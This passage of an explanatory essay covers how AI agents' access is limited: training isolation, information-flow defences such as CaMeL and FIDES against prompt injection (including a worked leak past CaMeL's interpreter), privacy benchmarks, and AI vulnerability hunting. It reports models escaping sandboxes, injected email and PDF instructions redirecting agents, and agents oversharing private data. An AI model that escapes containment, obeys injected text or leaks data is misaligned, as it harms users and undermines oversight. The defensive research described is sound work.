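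Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The agent is allowed to read the recipe site, and to read and act on the grocer's site. An instruction hidden in the recipe can't make it open the user's email if the check correctly rejects the email site as irrelevant. But the instruction could still get the agent to order the wrong things, or to type something it has read into a form on the grocer's site. The limits apply to whole sites, so separating harmless actions on a site from harmful ones requires rules on individual operations.

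### Training without the live internet

Sandboxes failed to contain AI models several times in 2026, including at OpenAI. The company has since removed one of the largest openings by training its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI had announced the change in October, and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that it cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security.

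The models still need web pages for some of their training. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that they now use a stored version of the web. A model can read a stored copy but can't use it to send anything out, so the same method could suit any task that only needs information from outside. It doesn't suit a task that needs today's prices, or one that has to change something on a real website.

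OpenAI combines three layers of isolation, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these layers, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

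This isolation ends when OpenAI's employees start using a model for their own work, before its public release. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and then relies more on the model's own behaviour, automated checks and monitoring.

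## If a task requires reading private data, can its use be limited?

Withdrawing permission to read data is less effective than withdrawing permission to act, because a model that has read a company's Slack messages can use what it learned for the rest of its session, even if it then loses access to Slack.

### Why reading differs from acting

An owner can stop a program from changing a file by withdrawing its right to do so, and can often undo earlier changes from a backup. PocketOS got its database back after the agent deleted it. If the agent had published the database instead, a backup would not have helped, because strangers would still have copies.

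Miller and Shapiro make a similar distinction within the object-capability model. A program needs a reference to use a file or device, and it can't get one by guessing. Access to plain data, however, is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is someone's private key. Anyone who remembers data can also repeat it without handing over a reference.

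A limit on private data has to apply either before the agent reads the data or to what the agent sends out. A designer can give the agent less to read, track the data and restrict where it can go, or have someone judge whether each disclosure is appropriate.

### Revealing only the answer

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues use *structured transparency* for the aim of allowing the desired uses of information without allowing misuse. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen standard for who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

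The main obstacle is that whoever receives information can usually do anything technically possible with it, which is called the *copy problem*. Trask and colleagues think this "can never truly be solved", so it matters how much the recipient gets in the first place. Recipients often get more than they need because sharing one fact tends to disclose others (the *bundling problem*). Someone who shows a driving licence to prove they are old enough to enter a bar also reveals everything else on the card. They couldn't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the bar would have no reason to trust it. Cryptography can let the holder prove a single fact from the licence without showing the rest.

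A calendar has the same problem. Suppose Dana asks a scheduling assistant to find an hour for a meeting with her manager, Tom. To do this, the assistant doesn't have to read her calendar. The calendar service can read it and return one word for each hour:

| Thursday | Dana's calendar | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pm | Nothing | Free |
| 2 pm | Chemotherapy, City Hospital | Busy |
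| 3 pm | Chemotherapy, City Hospital | Busy |
| 4 pm | Interview with a rival company | Busy |

Attenuation can apply to information, as when a scheduling assistant sees only which hours in a calendar are free or busy. An eight-hour working day has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of free and busy hours, so the assistant learns at most 8 bits about the day, equivalent to eight yes-or-no answers. The limit holds even if an attacker takes over the assistant, because the assistant can't send anyone details it never received, such as the name of a hospital in a calendar entry.

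The pattern can still reveal private information. If Dana is busy every Thursday afternoon for six weeks, Tom may guess why. Trask and colleagues call protection against such inferences *output privacy*. The service could reveal less by comparing both calendars and returning one hour that suits them both. But an assistant that kept rejecting the hour and asking for another could work out most of the pattern, so the service would also have to limit requests.

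The assistant also becomes less useful. It can't move a less important meeting to make room for an urgent one, because a board meeting and a haircut both appear as "busy". It can't allow for travel time without knowing where the appointments are. It also can't prepare notes for a meeting or tell Dana when she last saw the dentist. The service could add fields for whether an appointment can move and roughly where it is. Each field would make more tasks possible but would also disclose more during tasks that don't need it, unless someone chose the fields for each task.

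The calendar service still reads everything. A party that controls the flow of information usually has to see all of it and could misuse it, which Trask and colleagues call the *recursive oversight problem*. Some cryptographic methods let several computers calculate a result without any of them seeing the others' data, so two people's computers could in principle find a shared free hour without a trusted service. In 2020 these methods needed a lot of computation or communication, and general-purpose software for them didn't exist yet.

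Revealing less also makes an answer harder to check. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes an *edit problem*, in which a recipient can't tell whether the sender altered the information before sending it. Tom, for instance, can't tell whether Dana is really busy.

A fixed interface like this suits a single kind of task. For an assistant with varied tasks, *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the data for each task. One agent keeps the user's full profile but doesn't deal with the outside world. A *data minimiser* passes the details the task needs to a temporary agent, which contacts outside services and disappears when the task is done. An attacker who hijacks the temporary agent gets only those details. However, the minimiser learns its rules from how earlier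 tasks turned out, so its limits are less predictable than those of a service that can return only "free" or "busy".

### Tracking data through a program

Many tasks require an assistant to read whole documents. *Information-flow control* allows this but restricts where the contents can go. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before any data leaves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976.

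The best-known version for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, but its labels can also record who may read a piece of data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, and whose most recent email contains Bob's address. In simplified form, CaMeL turns the request into a program like this:

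```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send_email(to = address, text = "See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

1. A *planning model* writes the program. It sees the user's request but never the email, so text in the email can't add a step.
2. An *interpreter*, an ordinary program that runs the code line by line, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
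3. A second model, the *quarantined model*, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email, because one came from the other.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for `send_email`. If the address belongs to a contact the user trusts, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

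Suppose an attacker wrote the email and gave their own address as Bob's. The quarantined model may well return that address, but the interpreter tracks where it came from and stops before sending. Willison proposed the two models in 2023 without this check, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could then redirect a private document by changing the address.

Labels for privacy work in a similar way. In FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let a label list the people who may read a piece of data. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of x and y, then anything derived from both has the readers

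R(x) ∩ R(y),

and a message containing it may go only to people in that set. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and David may read another, the agent can send a summary of both to Bob and Carol but not to Ann or David. The agent has read everything, yet its authority to pass it on is narrower.

### What tracking costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL has a 67 percent completion rate on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent was also tested. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL offers a strong guarantee against unintended actions and data theft because its protection comes from the interpreter's rules rather than a model's ability to recognise attacks. They also say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

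Costa and colleagues' results show where the protection comes from and what it costs. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded once the system checked labels before each tool call, whether or not the agent used the rest of FIDES. The checks also blocked a lot of honest work, and FIDES recovered some of it:

| AgentDojo tasks completed, with no attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
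|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent with checks does badly because a language model's output could depend on anything the model has read. Once the agent opens one untrusted email, the system has to treat everything the agent writes afterward as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

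Hiding the text from the agent isn't enough when the agent's next step depends on it. If a user asks for a calendar event whenever an email proposes a meeting, the agent has to know whether an email proposes one. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer only yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction to reach the agent. It then copies the meeting's details into the calendar without showing them to the agent. A deceptive email could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

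Some failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Other failures occurred because the model confused variables. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41 to 68 percent.

Running CaMeL also takes much more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, the models had to read 2.82 times as much text as an undefended agent and write 2.73 times as much. Someone must also write and maintain a rule for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect the rules to become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of them.

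### Leaks in the tracking, and CaMeL's successors

Labels are also easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a way to get a secret past CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and a program contains these lines:

```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > limit:  poor = False
if poor:             rich = False
if rich:             send_email(stranger, "rich")
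```

If the balance is above the limit, the third line sets `poor` to false, and the interpreter labels `poor` as secret. It then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so it never labels `rich`. Because `rich` is still true and looks public, the email is sent, and the stranger learns that the balance is above the limit. An interpreter that labels only what it runs can miss this leak because the leak depends on a line that did not run.

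An attacker would have to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult when that model sees only the user's request. But people sometimes paste in a request that someone else wrote, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, so Tallam and Miller recommend screening the request itself.

Garby and colleagues built a language for agents in which labels follow every value. Their computer-checked proof shows that secrets can't affect public results, except for what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code, as CaMeL's planning model also does. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, but turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. At least for banking, then, the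 security doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as it did in CaMeL.

Other successors extend CaMeL to new settings. Christodorescu and colleagues note that both CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`. An agent that clicks on a screen has no such tools, and its planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes long programs that cover the many things the screen might show. On 17 tasks the models cost $5.40 in total, or $11.57 with an extra consistency check. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that when agents work in groups, protecting each one separately substantially reduced the number of tasks they completed, and extending the protection across the group usually reduced it a little more.

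### Errors that stay inside the text

None of this guarantees that the text is correct. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The program then runs as planned and sends the summary to the right person, but the summary is wrong. Costa and colleagues call this a *text-to-text* attack and don't count it as a successful injection, since it changes neither the agent's actions nor who receives private data.

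Harm can also occur after the agent produces its output. In Tallam and Miller's example, a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent's summary repeats the instruction, and an employee believes it is real and forwards the file. Tallam and Miller suggest checking each output for suspicious text before anyone sees it, but this check also depends on recognising attacks.

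A system can also use a model to look for private data that has been reworded or encoded. FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses ordinary code to track which protected records the agent has read. It then gives those records and the proposed output to a second model, which answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". By comparing the output with the records, the second model can detect a paraphrase or coded reference that a search for exact words would miss. But it can also make mistakes, unlike a rule that blocks every output derived from a record.

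### Judging whether a disclosure suits its setting

A list of permitted readers specifies only who may see a fact, but people's expectations also depend on the context in which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even if the doctor knows both. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, published in 2004, holds that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared.

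*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants follow such norms when nobody is attacking them. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, comes across the candidate's background check and includes details from it that the manager doesn't need.

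The experiment had 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications. For each task, a language model listed facts that certain people should not receive, and kept a fact only if it judged the disclosure inappropriate from three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers also had a model check that a privacy law prohibited the disclosure and that the agent could finish the task without it. They then reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a message that the recipient could understand without further reading. The agents didn't see the lists or the laws.

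All 12 agents completed more than 93 percent of the tasks on the first run, but the share in which they leaked at least one protected fact ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The leak rate also depended on the agent program. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 percent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code. Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0 percent of tasks.

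The agents were much better at protecting facts that look sensitive in any context. On average, they leaked 17.1 percent of the protected credit card details, but 76.5 percent of the booking details and 84.7 percent of the personal preferences. Protected information leaked more often from calendars than from any other application, which makes the free-or-busy service look more worthwhile.

These rates don't predict how often assistants leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between agents and the kinds of facts they failed to protect are more informative.

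A simple instruction can greatly reduce leaks of private data. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) told three models to name the recipient and what would be appropriate to tell them before writing anything. Among the tasks the models attempted, the share with a leak fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent. The share of tasks in which they included everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. A separate model that removed private details from finished messages also reduced leaks, but it had no information about each message's purpose, and only 22.5 percent of the messages still contained everything the recipient needed.

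It isn't always clear what an agent should share. In one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, a user asked an agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a status update with the remaining items. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12, including ones about a plumber and a vet, and the benchmark counted this as a serious violation. A sensible human assistant would probably have left out the vet, but the agent did more or less what the user said. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements may vary between cultures, organisations and users.

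Contextual integrity may also add less than it seems to. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, had GPT-5.4 check what five agents were about to send in 389 tasks, and varied only the test applied to each fact. With no check, the agents leaked in 46.8 percent of tasks. Checking whether the fact was personally identifiable reduced this to 26.5 percent, checking whether the task needed it to 19.7 percent, and checking whether sharing it was appropriate in context to 17.8 percent. The agents' messages stayed about as helpful in all cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any check at all, since even the test for identifiable facts, which ignores the task, accounted for about 20 of the 29 percentage points. The small lead for contextual integrity is weak evidence in its favor, because the list of facts that counted as private came from an earlier benchmark built on the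 same theory.

### When the answer has to give something away

In Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agent could always finish without disclosing any protected information. That isn't possible when the output has to depend on that information. Suppose Dana's chemotherapy clashes with her weekly meeting with Tom for the next six weeks. She asks her assistant to move the meeting and give Tom a reason, so that he doesn't think she is avoiding him.

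If the assistant sees only "free" and "busy", it can propose Wednesdays but can't explain why. If the calendar service also returns a category for each appointment, the assistant can tell Tom that Dana has medical appointments. Tom then learns something private, but the assistant can't reveal the diagnosis to him, even by mistake. Dana or the service has to decide beforehand that "medical" is the right amount to reveal, and the assistant would receive that category even when writing to a client.

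Strict tracking would block the message. Only Dana may read the calendar entry, so only she may read anything derived from it, including the words "medical appointment". Even a proposal to meet on Wednesdays depends on the entry. FIDES would let that proposal through if it contained no text from the calendar, because FIDES doesn't track how private data affects an agent's choices. Costa and colleagues thought preventing leaks through those choices too would rule out too many useful actions.

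The system needs an exception to share the reason itself. FIDES could allow answers below a certain size, but size is a poor measure of how private something is. The answer to "Is Dana being treated for cancer?" is only one bit, yet it gives away the whole secret. It would be better for Dana to approve this message to Tom. Tracking can still ensure that only the approved message leaves, and that a stranger's text in a meeting invitation can't trigger the exception.

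Contextual integrity is the only one of these approaches that helps decide what the message should say. An employee who needs time off would normally tell a manager that the reason is medical but not name the illness, and would tell a client only that she isn't available. An assistant could work this out without Dana labeling anything. But it would have to read the full entry first, and in Guo and colleagues' deliberately difficult tasks, even the most careful agent leaked about a third of the time.

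The approaches work better together, since each makes up for a weakness in another. The calendar service can withhold the diagnosis, so a bad judgement does less harm. The assistant can draft the wording, and the tracking system can hold the message until Dana has approved the text and the recipient. She can judge it well because she knows Tom and has only one short message to read.

None of this limits what Tom does next. He can forward the message to the whole department, and Dana would have to rely on his discretion, the company's rules or the law.

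## Does doing a narrow task safely require broad knowledge?

Limiting what a worker can read protects the people the data describes. But it can also make the worker's permitted actions more dangerous, because the worker often needs information from well outside the task to foresee harm and avoid it.

### Cleaning up a shared folder

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unneeded files from a shared folder and, following least privilege, gives it access to only that folder. The agent finds a file that nobody has changed for three years. A program in the accounts department reads this file every April to prepare the tax return, but the only trace of this is a line in the program's source code, in a folder the agent can't open. The file looks abandoned, so the agent deletes it without breaking any rule, and the program fails in April.

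Suppose 200 files in the folder look abandoned, but 10 are still in use, each by one program somewhere in the company. An agent that can read a random 30 percent of the company's programs will find three of the ten on average and delete the other seven. An agent that can read every program could save all ten, unless some program constructs the file's name only when it runs.

The same reasoning applies to many jobs besides deleting files:

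1. To avoid a harmful effect, a worker has to foresee it, unless someone else has already made it impossible.
2. Whether a change does harm often depends on things other than the thing changed, as PocketOS found when a storage volume turned out to hold its production database.
3. Nobody can list all of those things in advance.

A worker that can see only what it may change will therefore sometimes do harm that a better-informed worker would have avoided. Letting it read more is compatible with least privilege, which allows whatever access the job requires, because doing the job safely requires more reading than merely completing it.

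One design rule that fits this argument is to give the worker broad read access but narrow write access. The clean-up agent could read every program in the company but change only the shared folder. It needs the broad read access only to decide what to delete.

Making changes reversible reduces how much the worker has to know. If the agent can only move files to a holding area that the system empties after 30 days, a weekly program that needs one of them will fail while the file can still be restored. This wouldn't save `rates.csv` if the clean-up happened in June.

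A worker might also need to know less about what people want. Two people discuss this under *Task-directed AGI* on Arbital, a website with many articles by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One doubted that a system could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would count as harm. The other thought it might be much easier to build a system that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large ones it expects, so that the user can judge them. Such a system could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

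That seems right about values, but the agent still needs facts. An agent that has never seen the tax program can't report the program's failure as a likely side effect.

### What wide reading costs

An agent that reads all of a company's programs and settings will come across passwords, customer records and probably some text written by strangers. Since the clean-up agent also deletes files, it then has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and a person would have to approve its deletions. Limits on writing also have to cover every way the agent can change or send data, because an agent that can change only one folder but can send email can still leak everything it has read.

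The company could instead build a service that reads all the programs and lets the agent find out only whether any of them uses a given file. Like the calendar service that returns "free" or "busy", it would reveal one bit per question. But it would detect only the kinds of dependency its designers thought of. Suppose the company's lawyers have emailed the staff to keep everything about a certain supplier because of a lawsuit. No program uses those files, so the service would return "no", but an agent that could read the staff's email might find the instruction.

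For routine deletions, the service is probably the better choice, because most dependencies are of familiar types and the alternative greatly reduces privacy. But the service would be a poor basis for irreversible deletions.

### Drexler: knowing a lot while doing little

Giving a worker broad read access but narrow write access assumes that the worker can know a great deal without doing more as a result. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defended this assumption even for AI systems far more capable than people, using machine translation as the main example.

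A system that could translate any text as well as a skilled person would need to know about people's motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. Its task would still be narrow, because it would take in text in one language and return text in another. Developers have trained translation systems on huge general collections of text, which made the systems better at translating without making them pursue some other goal. No one had to define translation formally, because the training examples and scoring defined it implicitly.

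In an earlier report, Drexler proposed limiting what a system can do by controlling which specialised knowledge it receives and retains, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published both reports. In the 2019 report, he still allows for this approach but argues that it doesn't suit every task because subjects overlap too much. Training a system to translate chemistry textbooks goes better if it can draw on what it learned from mathematics, and translating a history of chemistry draws on both history and chemistry.

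Drexler thinks broad knowledge could also make a system safer. A system could learn from news, fiction, law and history to predict which actions people would approve of, and designers could use those predictions to screen an agent's plans. Drexler concedes that this screening can catch a misguided plan but may miss consequences that nobody predicted. To avoid those, the agent needs the kind of knowledge that the clean-up agent lacked.

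The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some bounded tasks, such as translation, call for knowledge of unlimited breadth.
2. What a system does depends on what its developers trained it to do and what it can output, not on how much it knows.
3. Training a system for a bounded task produces one that sticks to that task.
4. Therefore a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow scope of action.

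Drexler expects many other tasks to resemble translation in this respect, but says how many is an open question. He also warns that the same understanding would be enormously risky in, for example, an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint.

### Yudkowsky: hard tasks need general ability

Yudkowsky also sees advantages in narrow tasks. His *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence) describes a system that carries out a series of limited orders, each achievable with bounded effort. Designers could in principle keep such a system weaker than one that pursues open-ended goals.

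Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why this is difficult in practice. A general system uses the same underlying machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a separate hand-built module for each, so its designers can't make it good at one and bad at the other.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in September 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also learn to drive blue cars even if its developers never trained it on one. They may be able to make it *refuse* to drive blue cars, but they can't make it unable to drive them while keeping it very good at driving red ones. Yudkowsky suspected that proving theorems and manipulating people have more in common than they appear to,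 because humans do mathematics with reasoning abilities they first used on tools and on each other.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies a similar argument to systems that only give advice. In its example, every possible plan for curing cancer is ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the top plans would involve acquiring resources and power, since these help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring them would be bad for people. A system that only prints a plan therefore has the same problem as one that acts. Someone reading the plans could reject the bad ones only if they could recognise them.

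Put together, these sources suggest the following argument:

1. A hard enough task requires a search for plans that will work in the real world.
2. The ability to find such plans is general, so it serves other ends as well as it serves the task.
3. Training a system to do the task well gives it that ability, whether or not its developers want it to.
4. A system with that ability is dangerous if its aims differ from those of its developers.
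5. Therefore developers can't make a system safe just by giving it a hard task that is narrow.

### Where the two arguments conflict

Drexler and Yudkowsky's side disagree about Drexler's third premise, that training for a bounded task produces a system that sticks to it. Yudkowsky's side denies this for hard tasks, arguing that the training also produces an ability to plan for other ends. Neither side claims that knowledge is dangerous in itself.

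Translation can't settle this question because it may not be hard enough. Yudkowsky accepted that a system might prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns. So both sides think some impressive tasks are safe, but they disagree about where the danger begins.

A reply to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, apparently by Ngo, challenged this argument by replacing curing cancer with other tasks. The argument fails for beating a chess grandmaster, because chess programs do that safely. Ngo was willing to assume that it works for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company lies somewhere in between. The argument has the same form in every case, so something else has to explain why some tasks are dangerous and others aren't. Ngo thought a system could understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Evolution shaped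 humans to compete for power, whereas developers had trained language models mainly to predict text.

Others answered that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. This seems plausible, but it leaves open how much of either is too much. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* reports a similar impasse over a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which argues that certain tasks require a dangerous level of general capability. The critic had very different intuitions about those tasks, and both sides could offer little more than competing comparisons.

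Since 2019, people have begun translating with the same general language models that run coding agents, which counts against Drexler's third premise. A translation service today stays narrow mostly because its operator gives the model no tools, not because its developers trained it only to translate. Drexler's second premise still partly holds, because what a system can output limits what it can do.

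Restricting a system to written output gives more protection when the output is easy to check. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that every output has effects in the world, and even a translation can hurt someone if it gets a dose of medicine wrong. But a second translator can check a translation with fairly little effort. Checking a plan to cure cancer might take years, so the restriction gives much less protection in that case.

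### Finding flaws in software

In software security, the useful skill and the harmful one are nearly the same. Suppose a program sets aside 64 characters of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name will overwrite the data stored next to it. Someone who notices this can add the missing check, or can write a name whose extra characters take control of the program. The attacker may still have to get past other defences, but finding the flaw takes most of the effort.

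AI models quickly became good at finding security flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic limited who could use its strongest model for this work. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the programme had about 50 initial partners and that Anthropic expanded it in June.

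This kind of vetting limits who can use the skill, but each partner still gets a model that could also help an attacker. Anthropic relies on the partners to use it properly and keep their accounts secure.

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, with help from outside security firms that check the findings, and reports flaws to the people who maintain the code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

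| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but almost nine in ten of the reported flaws still had no known fix in November, so finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, at least for open-source projects.

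*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It compares 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger with only 217 marked as fixed, and calls this a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 217 also leaves out many of the patches in Anthropic's own total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but also finds that part of it misreads Anthropic's figures. It adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, which may be a large part of the benefit.

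VulnCheck's evidence about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine. Even if they confirm all nine, only 44 percent of the reports will be correct, compared with an overall rate of 94.2 percent in Anthropic's ledger. One project isn't enough to establish the true rate, but a volunteer who has to read 19 mistaken reports has less time for repairs.

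VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the programme were working, since its purpose is to let defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. We can't tell from any of these figures whether vetting has kept the skill from attackers.

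Any such protection is temporary. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, or *weights*, which anyone can download and alter. In 2025 these models tended to be six to twelve months behind models whose weights were not published, and the gap has since narrowed.

A model can behave better without becoming less skilled. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released in November, was better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to break out of sandboxes in controlled tests. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that developers may be able to train a model to refuse a task even when they can't train it to be incapable of the task.

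### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can keep some knowledge out of a model altogether. The difference between a model that refuses to help and one that is unable to matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of it.

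They chose biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, which let them study the problem without handling truly dangerous information. Their filter had two stages:

1. A simple program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 91 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need any further check.
2. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

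This took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main training data.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered data. On one test of the unwanted biology, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. These results are encouraging, but the models were small by current standards, and the filtered ones would be less useful to a virologist with an innocent question.

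The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million words and word fragments of the material the filter had targeted. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and one quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopedia text.

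O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run that many steps can run more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The biology documents and tests they used came from a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtering failed when the models were given the missing information at run time. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and gave the tested models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself, but then a person usually could too. Adding one of the older safeguards made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models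 were both trained further and given the abstracts.

The method also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, much as the clean-up agent has to know about the tax program. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of general tendencies such as rudeness, but not of precise scientific facts that appear in only a small share of documents.

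If so, filtering probably won't solve the problem in software security. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but a model that understands why the 64-character name needs a length check also understands what happens without one. Without that understanding, the model couldn't make the repair.

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the model's ability to use filtered-out knowledge supplied at run time can become an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could filter the training data and then connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. For example, the developer could provide virology in a vaccine researcher's session but not in an unknown user's, and could decide on access separately for each task.

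## What keeps authority in bounds when access cannot be reduced?

Some jobs need broad access however carefully anyone designs them, and people held such jobs long before software agents did. A system administrator who repairs a company's mail server can usually read the mail. A nurse on a night shift may have to open the record of any patient who comes in, and a police officer may have to look up any number plate. Their employers can't list the necessary messages, records or plates in advance, so they rely on four other arrangements:

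- Consent: a second person has to agree before an action takes effect.
- Review: the system records what people do, and someone checks the records afterwards.
- Penalties: people who misuse their access can lose their jobs or face prosecution.
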